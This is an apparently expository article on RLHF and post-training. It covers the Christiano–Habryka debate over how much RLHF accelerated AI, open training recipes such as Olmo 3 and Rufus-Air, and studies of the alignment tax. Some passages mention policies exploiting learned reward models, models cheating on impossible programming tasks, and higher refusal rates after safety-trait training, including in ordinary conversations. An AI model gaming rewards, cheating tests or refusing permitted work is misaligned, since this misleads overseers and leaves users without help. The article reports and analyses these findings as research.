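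Christiano thought Schulman, at least, would have built something as good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, according to Christiano, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, not because of RLHF. Schulman's own account supports the part about GPT-3, as he told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he had changed his team's direction after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

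The AI safety company Conjecture disputes the general assumption behind Christiano's argument in its reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argues that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard to make them so, and that few machine-learning researchers were at the cutting edge, so a valuable idea could go unused for years.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that making something happen sooner is a real effect, and the main kind most research has. He argued that the safety benefits began early, because researchers could move on to the next problem, while the commercial effects came later, when companies would have developed the method themselves. This position is consistent, but it depends on the early start having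 helped safety. Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up work had gone poorly with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to have started working only with later ones. He had expected some of these methods to work on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have worked on other things while waiting for RLHF to arrive, which he called the most compelling argument that his work had not had much impact.

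### Ten billion dollars

Christiano at first rejected the figure of $10 billion. He listed other influences on AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the original GPT-3. He complained that if each had an effect as large as Habryka supposed, the total would far exceed the variation they were meant to explain.

Habryka then set out his reasoning. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That gives

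$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

at the low end and $125 billion at the high end. ChatGPT would have to account for between 8 and 20 per cent of this product-dependent variation to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least $5 billion.

This resolved most of the disagreement about money. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. An increase of $10 billion on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion is 2 to 5 per cent, and he was "probably happy to agree" to that. He also corrected his own complaint. Independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than the sizes of their effects, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred causes that each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² =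 100²). A different commenter pointed out that effects can also overlap. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company by this kind of counting.

The inputs were still guesses. One commenter thought the largest companies could not sensibly spend as much as Habryka assumed, and suggested a combined figure of about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent. With a smaller total, $10 billion matters more, but it is also less likely that one product could have moved that much money.

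Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, citing a Reuters report on a study by the bank UBS. The study estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, faster than any consumer application before it.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of the added investment. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Including all other effects, he thought the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

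Neither gave a formula, but a simple model comes close to both estimates. Suppose that AGI arrives when investment reaches a certain level, that investment doubles every T years, and that ChatGPT raised it permanently by a fraction s. The date then moves forward by

weeks gained = 52 × T × log₂(1 + s).

If investment doubles every year, a 2 per cent increase in investment speeds up AI by 1.5 weeks and a 5 per cent increase by 3.7 weeks, close to Christiano's range. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and counted each dollar as three to five times as harmful. In the model, a 2 to 5 per cent increase then counts as 6 to 25 per cent.

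| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effective increase in investment | 2 to 5% | 6 to 25% |
| Weeks gained in the model (T = 1) | 1.5 to 3.7 | 4.4 to 17 |
| Weeks each estimated | 1 to 4 | 8 to 16 |

The multiplier alone can account for most of the gap, and Habryka said he was very unsure of it. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and he expected the extra money to attract more. The model's results also depend on growth, and would all be twice as large if investment doubled every two years.

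Both estimates describe the effect of the whole ChatGPT release. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, its share is 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot without RLHF would have had nearly the same effect, so in his view RLHF accounts for little of his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks.

He also expected the public to discover how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. Schulman said that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have come out on the same date and caused the same rush of investment without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that rush forward by 15 weeks. AGI would then arrive 15 weeks sooner only if all progress towards it depended on the rush, so 16 weeks looks too high on this assumption. But GPT-4 might have attracted less attention without a free chatbot before it,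 and ChatGPT's success may have affected when and how OpenAI released it. The growth of AI investment since then doesn't show which account is right, because a boom is consistent with both accounts, which differ over when it would have started.

In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a per cent. Over four years, 0.3 per cent is about four days, in line with his guess that he had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He still thought RLHF was valuable, but said that people overestimated how much it changed systems' behaviour compared with the alternatives. In the earlier discussion, he had said that the stronger case against safety researchers was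 that they had helped train language models at all.

Christiano also suggested that the number of people and companies entering the field might matter more than the weeks of acceleration. Habryka agreed and said this worried him most. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI labs, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to the race. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and sudden advances can alarm the public into supporting regulation.

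## Open training recipes: what preference rewards add beside checkable ones

Christiano and Habryka could not settle how much the reward model had contributed to ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI published no scores for the language model before and after each stage of training. Some developers of open models now publish such scores, including the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases its training data, code and intermediate models along with the finished ones.

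Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that several earlier open models trained on preferences did well in chat tests but lagged on mathematics and on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as word limits. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the Tulu 3 recipe adds a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports notable gains from this third stage in a later Ai2 model, at both sizes it compares. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three stages and gives scores after each. Other developers arrange the stages differently. Apertus 1.5, an open model listed in *Represented but misread* (2026), goes through reinforcement learning before preference training.

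### Preferences without a reward network

The preference stage in Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a set of scores: an output has a high score if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels, and the loss for one comparison becomes

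loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

This is the ordinary reward model loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of a network's scores. In the earlier example, a gap of 1.0 between two summaries meant a 73 per cent chance that the labeller would pick the better one. To produce the same gap at β = 0.1, training must raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Over an answer of 200 tokens, this is about 5 per cent per token.

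DPO needs no value function and no fresh samples from the policy, so it is much simpler to run than PPO. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that it has matched or beaten PPO at controlling sentiment and at summarisation.

A gain from DPO is evidence that comparisons contain something useful that imitation doesn't capture, but it is much weaker evidence about reward models. A reward model has to score new answers from the policy, and both its value and its characteristic failures come from how well it does so. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, most of them written by other models, and doesn't have to score new ones.

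The comparisons in Olmo 3 did not come from people either. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues usually took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer from a version with 0.6 billion. They did not check which answer was better. They call the approach delta learning because it depends on the difference in quality within each pair. For the version of Olmo that answers without long reasoning, they added pairs ranked by GPT-4.1.

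### Rewards from a check

In the third stage, the reward for mathematics and code comes from an answer key or a set of tests. For instructions with exact constraints, such as the number of paragraphs, a program checks each constraint.

The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

A = r − average r of the group.

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. The group average replaces PPO's value function, so there is one less network to train. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore spend much of their effort finding problems of the right difficulty.

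Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty and report that this did not cause over-optimisation. Unlike a learned reward, an answer key is guaranteed to be as accurate for strange answers as for familiar ones, so the policy can move far from its starting point without making the reward worthless.

About a fifth of the prompts in the third stage of Olmo 3 were chat prompts, which have no answer key. Qwen3 32B scored each response to them from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. A language model used this way is called a generative reward model. The stage is therefore mostly, but not entirely, a test of checkable rewards.

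### Scores after each stage

Ai2 trained Olmo Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Olmo Instruct models, which answer directly. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter versions, with the final Olmo 3.1 models in the "RL" columns.

| Type of task | Test | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RL | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
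| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Code | HumanEvalPlus | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Exact instructions | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Exact instructions | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
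| Knowledge | MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Preference training produced all of the gain in chat. Scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers and adjusts for their length, rose by 27.5 points for Instruct and 9.5 for Think. Reinforcement learning then reversed part of the gain for Instruct and all of it for Think. These changes are real, since repeated runs typically differ by only about a point.

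On tests of following exact instructions, the Think model scored slightly worse after preference training and far better after reinforcement learning. Its score on IFBench, which tests kinds of constraints absent from the training data, almost doubled. The Instruct model improved only a little on these tests, and more of its IFBench improvement came from preference training.

Preference training, which developers had mostly used to make answers more agreeable, also improved scores in mathematics and code, where answers can be right or wrong. It added 15.1 points to Instruct's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, before reinforcement learning added another 34.6, the largest gain in the table. For both models, preference training added more than reinforcement learning did on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems.

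Some of this improvement probably came from Qwen3 32B, the stronger model that wrote the preferred answers. Preference training brought Olmo to about Qwen3's level on AIME 2025. Olmo Instruct reached 23.3, compared with 21.3 for Qwen3 with reasoning off, and Olmo Think reached 70.7, compared with 70.9 for Qwen3 with reasoning on. Reinforcement learning then raised Olmo's AIME scores further. But Olmo remained well behind Qwen3 on LiveCodeBench.

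The first column of the table also needs care, because some of the benefit it shows for imitation came from checkable rewards. Much of the reasoning that Olmo Think imitated in supervised fine-tuning came from two earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason largely from checkable rewards.

### Taking the stages apart

Scores from successive training stages cannot show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without preference training before it. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by comparing reinforcement learning with and without earlier preference training on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Their average covers ten tests, none of which measures chat.

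| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On average, preference training alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two stages seem to improve largely different things. They overlap most on LiveCodeBench, where preference training alone added 7.3 points, reinforcement learning alone added 2.9, and the two together added only 5.6. These figures come from single runs, and the reinforcement learning lasted only 1,000 steps, so a longer run might have closed more of the gap.

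Another experiment on a model of the same size tested whether the comparisons mattered or only the good answers in them. The team took a model that averaged 70.3 and trained it further to imitate the preferred answers. Its average fell to 64.5, and it did worse on every test. When the team used DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, the average rose to 72.9.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so training it to copy them made it worse. A comparison indicates which of two answers is better, so a model can learn from it even if it should not copy either answer. In 2021, Anthropic had found a similar advantage when models ranked answers, and this experiment extends that finding to the answers a model writes. It is also a cleaner test than any in the InstructGPT paper, where the preference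 data and the written examples came from different prompts.

### Where learned rewards are risky

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with different rewards for different types of task. On mathematics, code and logic, rules set the reward by checking the answer and its format. On general requests, learned reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek's researchers gave two reasons for keeping learned rewards out of the reasoning stage. In a large run, the policy may find ways to exploit a neural reward model, and retraining that model takes more computing time and complicates the process.

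Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, made the same worry into a rule for the order of training. Their team, at Amazon, took an open base model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages. Rewards that are hard to exploit came first, and a learned reward model came last, so that the policy had the least time to find its mistakes. Four of the stages show the division of labour:

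| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checks | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Program tests | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instructions | Programs and a judge with a rubric | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Instructions | Programs and a judge with a rubric | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
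| RLHF | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The last stage is closer to the RLHF of 2022 than anything in Olmo 3, because a separate network scores the policy's own answers. That network is Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the policy. Chang and colleagues took only the prompts from the conversations with its 2022 assistant that Anthropic had published, and discarded the crowdworkers' choices.

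Win rates on Arena-Hard rose by 6 and 14 points, but the other tests the team monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, and AIME 2025 did not change. The reward model improved open-ended writing without making the policy better or worse at mathematics.

Arena-Hard is also limited because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, picks the winning answer. The result therefore shows that a policy trained to score well with one model also scored well with another. Chang and colleagues had also wanted this stage to make answers less harmful, because nothing earlier in the recipe checked for harm, but none of their benchmarks tests for it.

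Their failed experiments showed that the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints, so prompts involving exact instructions or agent tasks were unsuitable for this stage. When they used a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

### Judges with a rubric

Much of what people want from an answer is harder to check than a sum but easier to check than a poem. A rubric breaks such a request into specific questions about the answer. The instructions stage of Rufus-Air used 13,000 conversations, with an average of 2.7 questions each. One question was whether the answer avoided dishes with shellfish, given that the user had mentioned an allergy in the first turn. Programs answered the questions they could, and a language model answered the rest.

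This stage produced the recipe's largest gain, 24.7 points on Multi-challenge, and Chang and colleagues saw no serious exploitation of the judge. They think the judge was hard to exploit because following instructions was close to what the policy already did. The narrowness of the questions may also have helped, since an answer's length or confidence has less influence on a check for shellfish than on a rating of overall quality. The stage also included 14,000 prompts that programs could check without the judge, so the judge accounts for only part of the gain.

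*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) applies rubrics to writing and to advice on decisions. GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, a second model turns any explicit constraints into programs, and a third model grades the answer against the rubric and gives it an overall score. The weight on the overall score falls steadily during training, so the specific criteria count for more as the policy improves. This is a sensible precaution if the overall score is the easiest part of the reward to exploit.

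A narrow check has the opposite weakness, since an answer can have exactly the three paragraphs requested and still be useless. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on following exact instructions, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on a mixture that included judged chat gave a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. In that experiment, the judge's reward maintained the quality of the rest of the answer while the check improved its compliance with exact instructions.

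The judge only partly protected chat performance. Ettinger and colleagues first stopped training the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300. The extra steps raised IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1 but lowered AlpacaEval from 74.2 to 69.1, even though the judge was still scoring chat.

### Does a better judge train a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench. These benchmarks measure how reliably the reward model ranks better answers to a prompt above worse ones. The open recipes give reasons to doubt that a reward model with a higher score trains a better policy.

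Before their final stage, Chang and colleagues ran their reward model over three public sets of human comparisons. It separated preferred from rejected answers most clearly on HelpSteer3, where the average gap between their scores was 6.7, compared with 5.0 on a set from the website Chatbot Arena and 4.2 on Anthropic's set. Yet training went badly on HelpSteer3, a varied set, and the team used Anthropic's prompts instead. The reward model could separate answers already in the dataset, but had difficulty scoring the policy's new answers to the same prompts consistently.

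Ettinger and colleagues had a similarly disappointing result when they replaced their generative judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-4.1 and had stronger models write the answers it ranked. The trained model's average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 on the old data. AlpacaEval rose from 35.2 to 47.5, but several other scores fell. The average did not improve until the team made the rejected answers worse by including answers from weak models and always rejecting the lowest-rated one. That raised it to 57.4, and adding the Qwen3 pairs raised it to 60.4. Strong models all write fairly good answers, so even with an excellent judge, the answers may differ too little for the policy to learn much from them.

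Neither case is a controlled test, which would require training the same policy against several reward models with different benchmark scores and comparing the results. Both suggest that a reward model's accuracy on fixed answers is not all that matters. The answers it ranks must also differ in ways worth learning, and it must stay accurate as the policy changes. Accuracy had already slipped in this way in the Reddit project in 2020, when the reward model agreed with labellers less often about summaries from the trained policy.

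### Dividing the credit

Preference rewards are the most likely cause of the recent gains in open-ended chat and writing. Those gains appeared in both recipes when preference training began, and in Olmo 3 they shrank when it stopped. The evidence for the gains comes almost entirely from language models used as judges, but Ettinger and colleagues also tested their models by hand. Their testers almost always preferred a version trained to be concise, even though its benchmark scores were lower.

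Checkable rewards produced most of the improvement in exact instruction following, with help from rubrics in long conversations. They also produced much of the gain in competition mathematics, including a part that later models acquired by imitating DeepSeek-R1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training and goes straight from an instruction-following model to checkable rewards.

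Preference training raised Olmo's scores in code and mathematics, and the experiment with paired answers suggests that the gains came from more than imitation. But the preferences mostly rested on the assumption that a large model writes better answers than a small one. The training used mathematics from the 2017 method but almost no human judgment of the answers. It also used no reward model, so the gains are stronger evidence for learning from comparisons than for the reward model central to RLHF. In the one recipe where a reward model did score the policy's answers, it improved writing but left mathematics performance unchanged.

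## Alignment training and capability tests, 2025 to 2026

The open recipes trained models mainly to be skilled and pleasant to use, so their results do not show whether training a model to behave well, for example by being honest or refusing dangerous requests, reduces its abilities. Anthropic's 2022 experiments do not show this either, because the gains of its large models may have come from the helpfulness half of the training. An OpenAI study from June 2026 is the best recent evidence that training for good conduct need not lower capability scores. Studies of smaller models found losses of almost nothing to 30 points after safety or preference training.

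### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* tests whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in others. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction or shutdown, and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as medicine, law and engineering. A conversation about truthfulness in medicine, for instance, might contain an unsupported claim that a good answer should correct.

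Each conversation came with written criteria for what a response should do and which failures it should avoid. The reward was based on these criteria, much as in the rubric stage of Rufus-Air, not on human comparisons. The study is therefore evidence about alignment training in general, and only indirectly about reward models trained on human preferences.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The baseline used OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the other model, conversations about the traits replaced 5 per cent of that mix. This model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.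 On the 16 evaluations drawn from real users' conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points.

Two further runs help explain the improvement. In one, the trait conversations were all about health, yet the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the other run, the team used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not significantly improve on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven, so the better conduct came from rewarding the traits.

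### Four capability tests

The team also compared the baseline and the trait-trained model on four tests of ability:

| Test | Baseline | Trait training | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (realistic software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
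| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The researchers claim only that they found no evidence of lost capability. The gains in science and software engineering are clearly above zero, but the intervals for mathematics and instruction following include zero. The instruction-following data are also compatible with a loss of up to 3.5 points.

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and the error bars in its charts reflect variation among test samples. If the intervals in the table do the same, they cover how much the scores might change with different questions or answers, but not how much they might change if OpenAI trained both models again.

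Even if the gains are real, good conduct may not have caused them. Some of the 15 traits are forms of usefulness, such as fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer or moving an ambiguous task forward. The 12 domains include mathematics, scientific research and engineering, so the new data may have been good practice for the tests. The model rewarded for general helpfulness on the same conversations would be the ideal comparison, but the paper gives capability scores only for the baseline and the main trait-trained model. A model that cheats less on programming tasks might also solve more of them properly, which could explain part of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, but the researchers did not test this.

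Alignment evaluations also partly measure ability. For example, a model with more factual knowledge tends to score higher on a test of factual accuracy. The researchers examined the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between one evaluation and another. The correlation fell to 0.063 when they removed the part of each score that was predictable from the model's results in science, mathematics and programming. When alignment and capability scores rise together, both increases may therefore partly reflect the same improvement.

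The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a leading developer devoted 5 per cent of a reinforcement learning run to good conduct and saw no measurable loss on four tests. It is much weaker evidence that good conduct makes a model more capable.

### The cost of caution

A model can keep its scores in science and programming and still become less useful by refusing more requests. On the alignment evaluations, many of which contain requests that a model should refuse, the refusal rate rose from 13.2 per cent for the baseline to 23.9 per cent for the trait-trained model. The largest rise was on questions about emotional reliance on the AI, from 7 to 40 per cent. In everyday conversations, where there is usually less reason to refuse, the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, about one extra refusal in 80 conversations. The researchers acknowledged that the training can make a model somewhat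 more conservative in ordinary use.

When the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals do not explain most of the improvement in its behavior.

The researchers also tested whether the training had made the model less responsive to instructions. The trait-trained model was harder than the baseline to steer towards harmful medical advice, but just as easy to steer towards better advice. When a prompt encouraged bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09.

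### Losses in smaller models

The clearest evidence that safety training can reduce capability comes from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained two open chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 44.8 to 95.5 on StrongREJECT, which tests how models handle harmful requests, but fell from 64.3 to 51.9 on IFEval, which tests whether they follow exact instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3 to 43.3 on IFEval. On MMLU, which tests exam knowledge, the models lost only 1.4 and 2.1 points.

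*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training models to reason made them less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but lowered their reasoning ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers tried two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced reasoning ability more. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. Two datasets are too few to support that word, and OpenAI's result counts against it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

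Preference training can lower scores even when it is not mainly about safety. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a way to vary the strength of alignment after training. They added one extra layer to a model, trained only that layer with DPO, and blended the outputs of the model with and without it:

blended output = λ · (output with the layer) + (1 − λ) · (output without it).

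Here "output" means the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before DPO, and at λ = 1 it has the full effect of the training. Setting λ to 2 goes beyond what the model learned, and approximates training with a KL penalty half as strong. The preference data rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA:

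| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 57.01 | 56.37 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 60.05 | 57.26 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 60.65 | 58.44 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 57.92 | 59.59 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 54.74 | 61.05 | 61.07 |

Qwen's mathematics score fell from 82.22 to 65.50 as λ increased, but almost half of that fall came beyond λ = 1, the ordinary strength. At λ = 1, Qwen lost 9.5 points while Llama gained 3.6 with the same method and preference data. Both models scored steadily higher on truthfulness as λ increased. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which fits Qwen's two-point fall on MMLU better than its fall in mathematics.

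The extra layer may have caused part of the decline. On the second turn of test conversations, Qwen's score fell from 7.01 out of 10 to 6.70 with the trained layer at λ = 1. When the researchers used DPO to adjust the whole model on the same data, the score rose to 7.80. They report GSM8K results only for the version with the extra layer, so ordinary DPO might also have reduced the GSM8K score less.

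The largest loss comes from preferences that had nothing to do with good conduct. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer questions about company filings. Most of the 549 training pairs favoured long, detailed answers over shorter ones with the figures and dates removed. The rest favoured the right software tool over the wrong one. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on three tasks, with 160 questions for each:

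| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change (points) | 90% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company's ticker, a section and a date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 |
| Writing a call to a software tool | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 |

Before most of the runs, Yuan set a 5-point margin within which a score would count as unchanged. Extraction passed this test, but the tool task narrowly failed because an interval based on variation between questions extended to −5.31.

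Final accuracy at sorting queries ranged from 49 to 77 per cent depending on the random seed. If Yuan had trained only one model, the apparent loss could have been anywhere from 17 to 45 points. OpenAI's training was very different and may vary less from run to run, but this spread is a reason to be cautious about comparisons without repeated runs.

Scoring can also make accuracy appear to fall. Partway through training, average extraction accuracy was 99 per cent, but a strict comparison with the answer key put it at 62 per cent because the models had begun to write "1" where the key had "Item 1".

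### Predicting what people do

Standard tests measure whether a model gives the correct answer, but a model may also need to predict how people will behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this ability in 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and an "aligned" version from the same developer. They gave both models the record of a game up to a point where a person had to make a choice, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then measured how well the probabilities each model gave to the options correlated with 10,050 real decisions.

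The games lasted several rounds and involved bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, or a choice between cooperation and self-interest. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still led by about five to one when both models received the same prompt format, so the format was not the main cause of its advantage.

Aligned models did better when there was no history to consider. They won 57 to 14 on games played once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Even in the longer bargaining games, they won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, but lost 82 to 4 on later ones.

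Shapira and colleagues argue that general forgetting cannot explain this pattern, since it should have made the aligned models worse at everything. They suggest that training on approved answers shifts a model towards how people ought to behave, which helps when people act roughly as a textbook says they should but hurts when they bluff or retaliate. This explanation fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes approved answers more probable and others less probable. But "aligned" here covers everything developers did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, so the study cannot show whether preference training caused the loss, let alone whether training for good conduct did.

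### When a tax appears

Model size might explain OpenAI's better result, but none of these studies tested this by giving the same training to both a small model and a leading one. Anthropic's losses in 2022 appeared only in its smaller models, and the recent losses on standard tests come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI's model was presumably much larger. But when Sun and colleagues repeated their safety training on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, only the losses from DPO shrank steadily with size. DPO lowered IFEval scores by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points, while imitation lowered them by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0. In the bargaining games, the base models' advantage grew with size.

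The rest of the training data may matter as much. OpenAI kept 95 per cent of its usual mix, which could have maintained the model's other abilities, as pretraining text had done for InstructGPT. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this by adding 10,000 general examples to Qwen's safety training. The addition raised the IFEval score after training from 51.9 to 56.9 but lowered the StrongREJECT score from 95.5 to 73.2. General data can therefore protect ability while weakening the safety training. OpenAI did not report runs with other proportions, so the effect of keeping 95 per cent is also untested.

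The effect of the training method seems to depend on the model. On IFEval, DPO alone lowered Llama's score by 26 points and imitation alone lowered it by 10, whereas Qwen's score fell by 1 and 7 points, respectively. OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead. Training a model on its own answers may disturb it less than training it on a fixed set of answers, but none of these studies compared the two on the same data.

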